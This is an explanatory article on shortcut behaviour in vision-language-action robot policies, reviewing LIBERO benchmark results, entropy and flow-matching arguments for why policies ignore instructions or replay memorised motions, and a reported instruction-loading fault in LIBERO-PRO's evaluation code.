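# Shortcut behaviour in vision-language-action models: ignored instructions and replayed motions

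## How robots are trained to follow instructions, and what a shortcut is

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. Engineers usually make one by taking a model that can already answer questions about pictures and training it further on recordings of robots performing tasks. The aim is a single network that can do many tasks, with the instruction determining which one it does. On tasks that match the recordings, the better models succeed more than nine times in ten. When the instruction changes or the objects on the table are rearranged, many of them carry out a task from the recordings instead.

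For example, in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) asked a policy called π0.5 (a policy is the trained network that chooses the robot's actions) to put a plate on a cabinet. The familiar task was to put a bowl there, and the arm did that instead, with a clean grasp and a path much like the recorded one. The arm placed the bowl well, and the same policy kept succeeding under many changes of wording and appearance, so neither clumsiness nor general fragility explains the error.

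### What goes in and what comes out

Much of the evidence on shortcut behaviour comes from LIBERO, a simulated tabletop where a one-armed robot moves bowls, tins and bottles. According to Hugging Face's *LIBERO* documentation, the policy receives an image from the main camera, another from a wrist camera, and eight numbers for the pose of the hand and gripper at each step. It also receives the instruction. It returns seven numbers, six to shift and turn the hand slightly and one to work the gripper. A recorded demonstration averages about 160 steps.

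Most current policies predict these steps in action chunks, which are short runs of future actions produced by a single call of the network. Until the next call, the arm moves based on an old camera image. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran π0.5 with chunks of ten actions and executed five before calling the network again. SmolVLA, a smaller model, executes fifty by default.

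### Training by imitation

The robot learns its motions from human demonstrations instead of being programmed with them. A person guides the arm through a task while software records the images and movements. Training then adjusts the network until, for each recorded moment, it outputs roughly what the person did next. Researchers call this behavioural cloning, a basic form of imitation learning. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) supplies 50 demonstrations of each task, all recorded by human experts using a desktop controller.

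The training score measures only how closely the network's movements match those in the demonstrations. If a tin of soup stands in the same spot in all fifty demonstrations, a network that always reaches for that spot gets the same perfect score as one that finds the tin in the image and reaches for it.

Imitation comes at the end of a longer training process. Zhang and colleagues follow the π models through three stages: PaliGemma, a vision-language model with no robot training; a base policy trained on robot data; and a checkpoint (one saved version of a policy) fine-tuned on LIBERO. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a model that joins a seven-billion-parameter language model to two image encoders. Training the whole model on 970,000 robot episodes took 64 data-centre processors two weeks. By comparison, the LIBERO set that Hugging Face distributes for fine-tuning has 1,693 demonstrations for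 40 tasks, or about 42 per task. The final stage of training therefore uses a small set of demonstrations in which each task looks nearly the same every time.

While choosing which vision-language model to start from, the OpenVLA team found that two candidates did about equally well with a single object on the table. When there were several objects and the policy had to handle the one named in the instruction, one candidate scored 35 percentage points higher. With only one object present, the instruction makes little difference to what the robot should do, so single-object tests cannot show whether it has any effect on the policy.

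### Two ways of producing an action

OpenVLA represents movements as tokens, the vocabulary entries that a language model predicts. It divides the usual range of each of the seven numbers that describe a movement into 256 equal bins and assigns each bin a token. The language model had too few spare vocabulary entries, so OpenVLA overwrites the 256 least-used ones. The model then produces a movement as it would a sentence, one token at a time, and software converts the tokens back into numbers.

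π0, the predecessor of π0.5, works differently. As *Embodied Operators and Benchmarking* (2026) explains, it has a separate component for actions, the action expert, on top of the vision-language model, and it generates continuous values by flow matching. Flow matching turns random noise into an action chunk through a series of small corrections. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, set out the recipe for a small policy of their own. In training, software takes a recorded chunk *a* and a chunk of pure noise *ε* and blends them:

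blend = (1 − τ) · *ε* + τ · *a*

Here τ runs from 0, all noise, to 1, all action. The network takes the blend, the images and the instruction, and learns to predict *a* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the recorded action. At run time, when there is no recorded action, the policy starts from fresh noise and moves toward an action in ten equal steps, predicting a new direction before each one. The result is the chunk.

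The starting noise holds no information about the task, so the instruction can affect the motion only through the predicted directions, and researchers can intervene there. A token model gives a probability for each number it outputs, while flow matching directly gives only samples, which may be similar or vary widely.

A few models recur in the experiments. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA, fine-tuned differently so that it outputs whole chunks of continuous numbers instead of tokens. π0 and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, have about 3.3 billion parameters each. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 also uses flow matching. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes the earlier GR00T N1 as a vision-language model coupled to a separate action network that outputs 16 steps at a time. SmolVLA comes from Hugging Face.

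### LIBERO, and the scene that serves ten tasks

Liu and colleagues built LIBERO to study lifelong learning, which is how a robot can learn new tasks without losing old ones. They did not design it to test whether robots follow instructions, which explains much of what follows. VLA studies mostly use 40 of its 130 tasks, in four suites of ten. In every Spatial task, the robot must put one of two identical bowls on a plate, and the instruction identifies the right bowl by its location. In Object, the robot picks up a different grocery item in each task and drops it in a basket. In Goal, the objects and their places stay the same but the job changes, from opening a drawer to pushing a plate. Each task in Long combines more than one job.

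Objects start in nearly the same place in every demonstration. In the example scene file that Liu and colleagues print, the bowl may start anywhere in a five-centimetre square and the cabinet anywhere in a two-centimetre square. The simulator counts a rollout, one attempt from start to end, as a success if it meets a fixed condition called the success predicate, such as "the drawer is open and the bowl is in it". An arm that freezes and an arm that completes a different task both score zero, so the success rate alone cannot distinguish them.

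Unlike the other suites, Goal sets all ten of its tasks in the same scene. The opening image is the same for every task, so only the instruction shows which one the user wants. Most of the later arguments depend on this difference. In the other suites, the layout is usually enough to identify the task, because each target in Object appears with its own set of other objects, and the tasks in Spatial differ in where things start.

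*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that a single policy trained on all four suites still scored 100% on Object and 82 to 86% on Spatial when the instruction was unreadable. On Goal it scored 10%, which is what a policy would get by doing the same one of the ten tasks every time. Another policy managed only 61 to 64% on Spatial without readable instructions. It passed some tasks outright and failed others outright, so a few of those layouts are presumably too ambiguous to identify the task without the instruction.

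The small policy of Chen, Yang and colleagues has 49 million parameters and no vision-language model, yet it equals π0.5's average on LIBERO. Without the instruction, its success on Goal falls from 95.8% to 9.2%. A high LIBERO score therefore does not require much knowledge of language, but success on Goal does require some use of the instruction.

The plate is in the same place in every Goal demonstration, so a policy could treat the instruction as a label for one of ten motions without ever looking for the plate. Liu and colleagues found a hint of this in 2023, when they trained policies on Long with either the original instructions or bare tags such as "Task 5". The tags worked as well as the instructions, within statistical error, and the researchers concluded that the instructions had served only to tell tasks apart. This is weak evidence about VLAs, because the policies were small and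 predate the current generation, and the layout in Long identifies the task anyway. But it does show that a policy can pass the benchmark with an instruction that doesn't describe the task.

### Shortcuts and grounding

The idea of a shortcut is older than VLAs. In 2019 Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described *causal confusion* in imitation learning. Their example was a driving policy that can see the brake light on its own dashboard. In the recordings the light is on whenever the driver brakes, so the policy learns to brake when the light is on, and it drives worse than a policy that can't see the dashboard. A year later *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, collected many such cases from across machine learning. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on the standard test but fails when conditions change, such as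 identifying cows in images by the grass around them.

Robot researchers have since adopted both ideas. In *GuidedVLA*, Jia, Yang and colleagues use them to explain why the part of a VLA that produces actions often relies on background textures or camera artefacts. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) describes itself as the first study of the problem in policies trained on large pooled datasets. It attributes the problem to the make-up of those datasets.

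For instructions and objects, two shortcuts matter. Zhang and colleagues distinguish them by what determines where the arm goes.

In a **scene shortcut**, the scene determines the behaviour almost regardless of the instruction, so the arm does whatever it did in that scene during training. Other papers call this a vision shortcut or linguistic blindness.

In an **instruction shortcut**, the model uses the instruction to select a memorised motion or place, regardless of where the object now is. Chen, Hou and colleagues call this instruction-action binding. They stress that the model still uses the camera throughout to help the arm carry out the chosen motion, but that the camera images have too little influence on which motion it chooses.

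The designers wanted the policy to use **grounding**, which means finding the thing that the instruction names in the current image and using its position to act.

These types are idealised. A single policy can mix them, as Zhang and colleagues found with π0.5. Of the six released models they tested, three mostly followed the scene and three mostly followed the words.

All three types produce the same motion on the original tasks, so an experimenter has to change something to tell them apart. Chen, Hou and colleagues sort the possible changes by their effect on the correct action. A **nuisance change** alters wording or appearance but not the required action. A **counterfactual change** alters the instruction or the scene so that a different action becomes correct.

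*TGRPO* (2025) lists the Object task "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket". Suppose butter is one of the other objects in the scene, but in a different spot from where it sits when the task is to pick up the butter.

| Change | Correct action | Scene shortcut | Instruction shortcut | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded: "put the tin of alphabet soup into the basket" (nuisance) | As before | Succeeds | Succeeds, if the new wording still selects the soup task | Succeeds |
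| Recoloured: the tin has a new label (nuisance) | As before | Succeeds, if the scene still looks familiar | Succeeds | Succeeds, if the tin is still recognisable |
| Swapped: soup and butter trade places (counterfactual) | Reach to the butter's old spot | Reaches to the soup's old spot and takes the butter | Reaches to the soup's old spot and takes the butter | Takes the soup |
| New target: "pick up the butter and place it in the basket" (counterfactual) | Reach to the butter where it stands in this scene | Takes the soup | Reaches to where the butter stood in the butter task's demonstrations | Takes the butter |

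The two nuisance rows cannot separate the columns. If anything they can favour the shortcuts, because a policy that really looks for the tin may miss it under a strange label, while a policy that reaches for a remembered spot loses nothing. High scores under rewording and recolouring are therefore compatible with no grounding at all. (The border is also a little soft. A replacement object with a different shape may need a different grasp, and then the change is no longer a mere nuisance.)

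A position swap can show that grounding is missing, but not which shortcut is responsible, because the soup's usual place and the scene's usual destination are the same spot. The new-target test separates the two locations. However, when the request matches no demonstrated task, a policy with an instruction shortcut has no memorized motion for it. Chen, Hou and colleagues model this case as a lookup in which the policy matches the new instruction to the nearest demonstrated one and performs that task.

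The plate-and-cabinet example fits this explanation. Its scene comes from Goal, where ten tasks share the same picture, and π0.5 completes those tasks more than 90% of the time when given their usual instructions. No policy could do that from the picture alone, so the instruction must normally influence which task the arm performs. An instruction to put a plate on a cabinet is also similar to one to put a bowl there.

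## Why the training data permit shortcuts

Operators usually collect robot demonstrations one task at a time, arranging a table and repeating the task dozens of times before setting up the next. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this practice ties each scene to one instruction, so that an image of a cabinet nearly always comes with the instruction "open the cabinet". It also ties each instruction to one motion, because the cabinet hardly moves between repetitions. A network can then reproduce the demonstrations from the image alone or from the instruction alone, with about the same training score either way.

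### What each input gives away

The conditional entropy H(T | s) is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the task T once the scene s is known. It is zero if the scene determines the task, and one bit if the scene leaves two equally likely tasks. H(T | ℓ) is the same quantity for the instruction ℓ. According to Chen, Hou and colleagues, H(T | ℓ) is close to zero throughout the LIBERO demonstrations, and H(T | s) is close to zero in every suite except Goal. In Goal, where ten tasks share one scene, H(T | s) is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

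When H(T | s) is near zero, the instruction adds almost no information beyond the scene, so a model can fit the demonstrations using the scene alone.

An instruction should identify the task, so H(T | ℓ) = 0 is harmless by itself. It permits a shortcut when all the demonstrations of a task also follow nearly the same path. The instruction then predicts the motion as well as the task, and a network can fit the data without locating any objects.

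In a toy dataset of 100 demonstrations, an arm reaches left or right for soup or butter. In scene 1, the soup is on the left and the butter on the right. Scene 2 is the same, with a milk carton behind the soup and butter. In scene 3, the two have swapped places. The table shows four ways of dividing the 100 demonstrations. For each, it gives the uncertainty that remains about the motion (left or right) when a network has only the image or only the instruction.

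| Dataset | Demonstrations | Bits left after the scene | Bits left after the instruction | Best score from the scene alone | Best score from the instruction alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | "Soup" in scene 1 (50), "butter" in scene 2 (50) | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Shared scene | "Soup" (50) and "butter" (50), all in scene 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Single instruction | "Soup" in scene 1 (50) and in scene 3 (50) | 0 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
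| Crossed | Both instructions in scenes 1 and 3 (25 of each combination) | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

The paired dataset resembles most of LIBERO, and both shortcuts fit it perfectly. The shared-scene dataset resembles LIBERO-Goal. It rules out the scene shortcut, but a network can still learn to reach left whenever the instruction mentions soup. If that network is asked for the soup in scene 3, it reaches left, where the butter now stands. Only the crossed dataset requires a network to combine the scene and the instruction, because either one alone predicts the correct direction no better than chance.

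Real data are less regular, but a few exceptions make little difference. If one in every hundred demonstrations in the paired dataset broke the pattern, the remaining uncertainty would be about 0.08 bits and the shortcut would still be right 99% of the time, so abandoning it would reduce the training loss very little.

### When the image predicts the instruction

Lian and colleagues make the argument about scenes in Bayesian form. They write *v* for the images and *a* for the action. The probability of an action and an instruction occurring together, given the images, factors in two ways:

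π(a | v, ℓ) · p(ℓ | v) = p(ℓ | a, v) · p(a | v)

Dividing by p(ℓ | v) gives the policy:

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(ℓ | a, v) · p(a | v) / p(ℓ | v)

The term p(a | v) describes which actions a the arm usually takes given the images v of a scene. The instruction ℓ can change that only through the ratio p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v), which measures how much more probable the instruction becomes when the action is known as well as the images. If the images already reveal the instruction, both probabilities are close to 1, and so is their ratio. The policy is then π(a | v, ℓ) ≈ p(a | v), which does the scene's usual task.

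In the paired dataset, scene 1 always comes with "soup", so the ratio is 1/1 and the instruction does not change the probability of the action. In the shared-scene dataset, "soup" has probability 0.5 given the scene but probability 1 given the scene and a leftward reach. The ratio is 2, so adding the instruction raises the probability of reaching left from 0.5 to 1.

The derivation assumes that p(ℓ | v) is sharp, meaning that each training image is paired with practically one instruction. It also applies only to combinations of scene and instruction that occur in the data. "Butter" never occurs with scene 1 in the paired dataset, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and the demonstrations do not determine what a network will do in that case.

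Lian and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from a bound on the information that the instruction and the action share once the images are known:

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

If H(ℓ | v) is zero, this shared information is zero too, and they infer that ordinary training cannot teach any dependence on language beyond what the images already supply. The bound is correct, but it describes the data, not the trained network. A network that reads only the instruction fits the paired dataset just as well as one that looks only at the scene, and it would correctly reach right for "butter" in scene 1. The collapse to p(a | v) is therefore only one of the solutions that the data allow.

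Their attempt to measure H(ℓ | v) is also hard to interpret. They measured their baseline model's loss when predicting Goal's instructions from the images and got 8.51 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A predictor that gave the ten instructions equal probability would have a loss of only 2.3 nats for a whole instruction. The 8.51 figure probably reflects how poorly a network predicts text after fine-tuning for movement more than it reflects the ambiguity of the scenes.

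### Policies that never see an instruction

If the scene reveals the task, a policy trained without instructions should perform nearly as well as one trained with them. Lian and colleagues tested this in three pilot experiments. They connected Qwen3-VL, a four-billion-parameter vision-language model, to a GR00T-style action network and hid the instructions during training.

The first pilot used 24 tabletop tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark. On average, the policy without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, against 47.8% for the same design with instructions. The differences were much larger on some individual tasks. The policy without instructions was better at putting a bottle in a cabinet (70% against 46%) and much worse at moving an object from a plate to a bowl (26% against 60%). With 50 attempts at each task, the second gap is too large to attribute to chance,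 so instructions probably matter for some tasks even though the averages are close.

The second pilot covered all four LIBERO suites with a single policy.

| Suite | Trained without instructions | Trained with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

The entropies predict this pattern, including the one-in-ten score on Goal. On Spatial, a policy that never had instructions reaches 90.2%, while the policy in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* fell to between 61 and 64% once its instructions became unreadable. The two designs differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the layouts identify most Spatial tasks and that the policy with instructions had come to rely on them even though the scenes permitted a shortcut.

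In the third pilot, Lian and colleagues trained policies with and without instructions on BridgeData V2 and Fractal, two large sets of recordings from physical robots. The training error was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. They call these comparable, though the error without instructions is more than 60% higher. They then ran the policies in SimplerEnv, a simulation whose images look noticeably different from the recordings. The policy without instructions almost never succeeded, while the same design with instructions had an average success rate of 55.2%.

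Lian and colleagues regard this last failure as the key evidence for the shortcut. It shows that a policy can fit recordings fairly well from images alone and then be useless where the images look different. Because this policy received only images, its failure does not show how heavily a policy *with* instructions relies on the same visual cues. The other two pilots have the same limit, since all three measure how well a policy can perform using only images.

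The *MESA* benchmark (2026) varies both the set of objects and their placement between episodes, so the opening image reveals little about the task. When π0.5 received a random instruction from the benchmark, its success rate dropped substantially, and it succeeded only when that instruction happened to be the correct one. The same model family can rely on the scene instead of the instruction elsewhere, but it depends on language when the scene does not reveal the task.

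### When the instruction predicts the motion

The Bayesian collapse does not occur in Goal because its scene fits ten instructions. The instruction shortcut still occurs, and Chen, Hou and colleagues use the flow-matching objective to explain why.

Let x stand for the blend of noise and recorded action, (1 − τ) · ε + τ · a, from which the network learns to predict the direction a − ε. Training minimises the squared error of that prediction. For squared error the best possible answer is always the average of the target, given everything the network can see:

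best direction = E[a − ε | x, τ, s, ℓ]

Now suppose that each instruction always comes with the same motion, written a(ℓ). The blend then reveals the noise exactly, as ε = (x − τ · a(ℓ)) / (1 − τ). Substituting this into a − ε gives

best direction = (a(ℓ) − x) / (1 − τ)

A network can reach the lowest possible error while ignoring the scene, by using the instruction to look up a motion and steering the noise toward it. Chen, Hou and colleagues state this as an approximate result for data in which the instruction nearly determines the motion, an assumption the derivation needs.

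The toy data show what happens when the assumption fails. Let −1 stand for a reach to the left and +1 for a reach to the right. In the shared-scene dataset "soup" always means −1, so the lookup makes no error. In the crossed dataset "soup" means −1 half the time and +1 the other half. At the start, when x is pure noise, the best prediction from the instruction alone aims at the average, 0, and misses by 1 every time. A network that also uses the scene makes no error at all, so training now has a reason to prefer it. (A network confined to the instruction would not necessarily freeze in the middle. Flow matching can represent both motions, but the random noise would choose between them.)

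The assumption holds only approximately in LIBERO. Objects shift by a few centimetres between demonstrations, so the model still needs camera images to guide the final approach.

This argument depends little on flow matching. A policy that predicts action tokens learns the probability of each action given its inputs, and if the instruction determines the action, that probability doesn't depend on the scene either. Swapping the scene and the instruction in the derivation gives the scene shortcut instead. In both cases, different solutions fit the training data equally well, so something other than this fit must determine which one the policy learns. The six released models that Zhang and colleagues tested split three to three, which suggests that policies can learn either one.

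### Pooled datasets and their gaps

Pooling recordings from many laboratories does not ensure that a policy learns to ground its instructions. Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection, holds more than a million episodes. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues describe three policies trained on it that consistently picked up a coke can in simulation when instructed to "put the spoon on the towel". The two tasks come from different parts of the collection.

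They examined 27 of its sub-datasets, a selection that developers have used to train several well-known policies. For each episode they took the first image and turned it into a list of numbers, its features, using two pretrained vision networks. They then defined the diversity of a sub-dataset over pairs of images *x* and *y*:

diversity = 1 / average of exp(−t · ‖x − y‖²)

If all the images are identical, the average and the diversity are both 1. As the images spread apart, the average shrinks and the diversity grows. The constant *t*, set to 20 when comparing diversity, makes only close pairs count. A second measure, disparity, applies the same formula to pairs drawn from different sub-datasets.

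By these measures, the robot data form tight clusters with gaps between them. Each sub-dataset is far less varied than standard image collections such as ImageNet. Even DROID, a newer robot dataset built for variety, is several orders of magnitude less varied than those collections. Most sub-datasets contain fewer than ten distinct tasks. Only 165 of the collection's 182,158 tasks appear in more than one sub-dataset, and only 3.7% of sub-dataset pairs share any task. An image is therefore enough to identify its sub-dataset, which narrows the task to a handful of possibilities.

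Xing and colleagues work out how strong such a cue can be. Take two sub-datasets of equal size that have no object positions and no camera viewpoints in common, and suppose that position and viewpoint vary independently within each. Seeing the viewpoint tells you which sub-dataset you are in, which is worth exactly one bit, and tells you nothing further about the position. The total entropy of the positions is one bit plus the average of the entropies inside the two sub-datasets, and the same holds for viewpoints. Dividing the shared bit by the mean of these two totals gives the normalised mutual information:

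strength of the false cue = 4 / (D + 4)

D is the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets. If each sub-dataset has one position and one viewpoint, D is 0 and the strength is 1, which means the cue is perfect. If each has four equally common positions and four equally common viewpoints, D is 8 and the strength falls to one third.

The formula supports the advice to vary each sub-dataset more, but variety only dilutes the cue. However large D becomes, the viewpoint still provides one full bit of information about which sub-dataset a sample comes from. Overlap can remove the cue entirely, because if both sub-datasets use the same viewpoints equally often, the viewpoint no longer indicates the sub-dataset.

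The assumption of independence within each sub-dataset does not always hold. Xing and colleagues show that in one sub-dataset, recorded in a Berkeley laboratory, people moving about changed the background at the same times as the task changed, so background and task were correlated.

Their controlled tests use a simplified LIBERO-Spatial with one bowl instead of two. They trained policies on data that paired one range of camera viewpoints with one set of bowl positions and a second range with a second set, then tested the policies with the pairings swapped. They varied the width of each viewpoint range, the distance between the ranges, and the number and layout of the positions. Human judges watched the videos and scored each attempt 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an ambiguous one and 0 for none.

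All three policies, including π0, initially relied entirely on the shortcut and never succeeded. Increasing the variety within the sub-datasets or reducing the distance between them first lowered the shortcut scores and then raised success above zero. The exception was Diffusion Policy, which receives no instructions. More varied bowl positions did not help it, perhaps because no instruction indicates which feature of the image matters.

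More variety can also make performance worse. When the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own, the success rate of MiniVLA, a small VLA, fell to zero. Each viewpoint now identified a task, which gave the model a better shortcut.

The researchers also tested the idea on a physical arm. They trained π0 on demonstrations of "place tissue bag into the plate" recorded only from the left camera and "place snack bag into the plate" recorded only from the right, with both bags on the table each time. When they swapped the cameras, the model's shortcut score was 0.6 and it succeeded 20% of the time. They then added demonstrations of a third object from both cameras. The shortcut score fell to 0 and success rose to 75%, even though the two original tasks still came from one camera each. The test had only ten attempts per condition, and the third object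 added data as well as overlap between the camera views, so the test does not completely isolate the effect of overlap.

Xing and colleagues also suggest why models trained on pooled data tend to rely on the image. In a simple linear model that starts from zero, the first training step strengthens each input in proportion to its covariance with the action. Images from different laboratories differ greatly, while their instructions are similar ("pick up", "place", "open"), so the first step strengthens the image more. This argument covers only the first step of a very simple model and may not carry over to large networks, but it offers a possible reason why models trained on Open X-Embodiment use the scene when the scene and the instruction predict the action equally well. By the same argument, the image has a smaller initial advantage in LIBERO, where the tables are nearly identical.

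### Fixed positions in LIBERO-Object

How well a memorised motion works depends on how much the objects' starting positions vary. LIBERO's task files declare a range for each starting position. In *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, Allada, Bhatia and colleagues compared those ranges with the fifty starting states supplied for each task. In the Spatial, Goal and Long suites, the objects fill their declared ranges. In the Object suite, the files declare a 5 by 5 cm square for the target, but the supplied positions span only 0.0 to 1.9 cm, depending on the task. In six of the ten tasks, the target's position is the same in all fifty states, to the precision of the file format.

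An object's placement radius is the radius of the smallest circle that contains all of its starting positions. For the targets in Object it averages 0.30 cm, compared with 1.48 cm in Goal, 2.15 cm in Spatial and 3.10 cm in Long. The ten Object targets also occupy only two places on the table, 22 cm apart, with five tasks at each, so knowing which of the two places to reach for is enough to locate the target to within about a centimetre.

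To test whether this affects success, Allada and colleagues wrote a controller that receives only the task's number, with no image or instruction. It looks up the target's average position and goes there. On the alphabet-soup task, it succeeded in 25 of 30 trials, but in only 10 of 30 when they resampled the soup's position from the full declared square. Given the soup's true position, the same controller succeeded in all 30 new arrangements, so the new positions were not harder to reach.

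This intervention shows that a memorised location can earn a high score on the one task it covers, but it does not show that trained policies exploit the fixed positions. A trained position predictor fell from 19 to 13 successes, though the drop could be due to chance. The audit also covers test states, not demonstrations.

Fixed positions are only one way that benchmarks permit shortcuts. Allada and colleagues note that other researchers have solved LIBERO tasks at high rates without any language. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) describes a probe that also works without language. It receives the images and, instead of an instruction, a task code that starts as random numbers and so carries no meaning from a language model. On 24 RoboCasa manipulation tasks, its strongest version succeeded in 226 of 1,200 attempts (18.8%). That low score could reflect the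 weakness of the probe as well as the difficulty of the tasks, but it suggests that replacing the instruction with such a code does not work well on every benchmark.

### More demonstrations of the same kind

Collecting more data, a common response to a weak policy, may not help here, because the entropies depend only on the proportions of the demonstrations. If the shared-scene dataset grew from 100 to 400 demonstrations in the same proportions, "soup" would still always mean left, and the lookup would still make no error.

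Chen, Hou and colleagues tested this by training π0.5 on 25%, 50% and 100% of the original LIBERO demonstrations, for 30,000 steps each time. They ran 500 rollouts for each score. The table gives success with 25% and 100% of the demonstrations on the familiar tasks, after a position swap, and when the instruction named a different target.

| Suite | Familiar tasks, 25% → 100% of data | Position swap, 25% → 100% | New target, 25% → 100% |
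|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 95.2% → 90.0% | 53.6% → 55.4% | 22.6% → 21.2% |
| Object | 98.2% → 97.8% | 39.6% → 23.8% | 20.2% → 16.6% |
| Goal | 90.6% → 93.6% | 36.0% → 40.2% | 16.2% → 19.4% |
| Long | 94.0% → 94.4% | 14.4% → 15.2% | 16.2% → 15.0% |

At every amount of data, every counterfactual score stayed at least 34 points below the score on the familiar tasks. The smallest gap, 34.6 points on Spatial, came as much from a drop in the familiar-task score as from any improvement after the swap. A quarter of the demonstrations was enough for the familiar tasks, and adding the rest barely improved the counterfactual scores.

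Each point comes from a single training run, so the apparent decline on Object swaps is uncertain. In a related comparison, that score had a standard deviation of about seven points across repeated runs. The researchers also kept the language model frozen, which may itself have kept the new-target scores low. The sweep covers only a fourfold range of very similar recordings.

Training data that permit shortcuts lack what Chen, Hou and colleagues call *conditional action support*, meaning demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different motions in scenes that look different. Some existing datasets include such demonstrations. In CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, the drawer, slider, switch and button are in different positions in each of the three training scenes, so "open the drawer" does not always require the same motion.

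## Success rates when the scene or wording changes

In October 2025, two teams published versions of LIBERO that change the test tasks but keep the original training demonstrations. Policies that score above 90% on the original tests did far worse on the changed ones, and some never succeeded. Both teams concluded that the policies had memorised their tasks and paid little attention to instructions. Researchers have since found a fault in one benchmark's code that invalidates part of this evidence, but the fault does not affect the failures that occur when objects swap places.

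### LIBERO-PRO

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 on LIBERO tasks changed in five ways, with 50 attempts at each task. Three are meant as nuisance changes: new colours, textures and sizes for the objects, new wording for the instructions, and new backgrounds and lighting. The other two are counterfactual changes. One moves the objects, and the other asks for a different target or action, using elements that appear in training.

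Moving the objects or changing the task lowered success rates the most, in some cases to 0%. On Goal with moved objects, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time, while OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded.

The team also moved a target object gradually away from its usual place. Success rates fell to zero once the displacement passed 0.2 units for OpenVLA and π0, and roughly 0.4 for π0.5. If these units are metres, as in LIBERO's scene files, the limits are about 20 and 40 cm, several times the few centimetres by which objects shift between demonstrations. That would mean the policies can correct for a fair amount of displacement, which an arm replaying fixed coordinates could not do.

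Zhou and colleagues describe individual rollouts of the task "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". When they put a tin of alphabet soup where the dressing usually stands, the arm took the soup. When they removed the dressing, the arm closed its gripper on empty air. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx", the arm moved almost exactly as before and fetched the dressing. In another test, the policy could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but it failed when one instruction combined both tasks.

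These rollouts are hard to interpret. The salad dressing task belongs to the Object suite, where the scene identifies the task, so a policy could follow every readable instruction and still rely on the scene when the text is gibberish. The instruction "xxx" also has no correct response. When the dressing is removed, the sensible response is to stay still, but no demonstration shows this. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a successor from an overlapping team, describes the same patterns and adds that they do not by themselves establish memorisation.

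### LIBERO-Plus and the claim that policies ignore language

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table shows two of the models and the average drop in success rate across all ten.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | Average loss, ten models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | – |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% | 62 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 60 |
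| Image noise and blur | 76.7% | 79.4% | 40 |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 30 |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 30 |
| Instruction wording | 81.5% | 61.0% | 25 |
| Background textures | 92.4% | 78.5% | 23 |

Changing the wording had the second-smallest effect, even though some rewordings were extreme. One instruction to push a plate became "propel the flat surface used for holding food" toward the cooking area. Fei and colleagues considered three explanations for the small drop in OpenVLA-OFT's success rate: the model might understand language well, match a few keywords, or ignore the instruction. They thought keyword matching was unlikely because rewordings like the plate example removed the keywords but lowered success only slightly.

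Fei and colleagues ran two more tests to decide between the remaining explanations. In the blank-instruction test, OpenVLA-OFT received no text, and its success on Object barely changed. In the replaced-goal test, also on Object, they asked for a different item in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, and changed the success predicate to match. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually reached for the original item. They concluded that the models tend to ignore instructions completely.

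The conclusion that the models ignore their instructions is reasonable for OpenVLA-OFT on Object, but not for all ten models. A policy that ignored its instruction would succeed just as often after the wording changed, whereas π0's success rate fell by 33 points and the original OpenVLA's fell by 50. The average loss from rewording was 25 points, which is small only compared with the loss from moving the camera.

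Fei and colleagues ran the blank-instruction test on all four suites but describe a significant drop only on Long. This is puzzling because other policies scored only about 10% on Goal without readable instructions, so success on Goal should have dropped too.

Another of their tests separates two changes that the "object layout" row combines. For several models, including π0, adding unfamiliar objects to the table had little effect on success rates, but moving the target lowered them much more. Only moving the target is a counterfactual change.

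### Instructions that never reached the policy

Each changed LIBERO-PRO task has a file that describes the scene, the success condition and the new instruction. Chen, Hou and colleagues report that the released evaluation code took the instruction from the file's name, which still contained the original wording, instead of from the file's contents, but the simulator checked success against the changed task. The researchers add that the benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged the fault and recommended a fix.

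The fault affects the two LIBERO-PRO tests that change the instruction, Semantic and Task. Suppose a Task test changes the request from salad dressing to alphabet soup. The policy still receives "pick up the salad dressing" and scores zero if it obeys, so a low score isn't evidence that it ignores instructions. In a Semantic test, the policy receives the same words it saw in training, so a high score doesn't show that it can handle a paraphrase.

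Any Task or Semantic score produced with that code is therefore uninformative. This removes the support for one of LIBERO-PRO's two main results, that performance collapses when the task changes. It also undermines the paper's claims about paraphrases, which were already inconsistent. In one place LIBERO-PRO describes the policies as severely sensitive to minimal rewording, and in another it attributes their apparent stability under rewording to overfitting.

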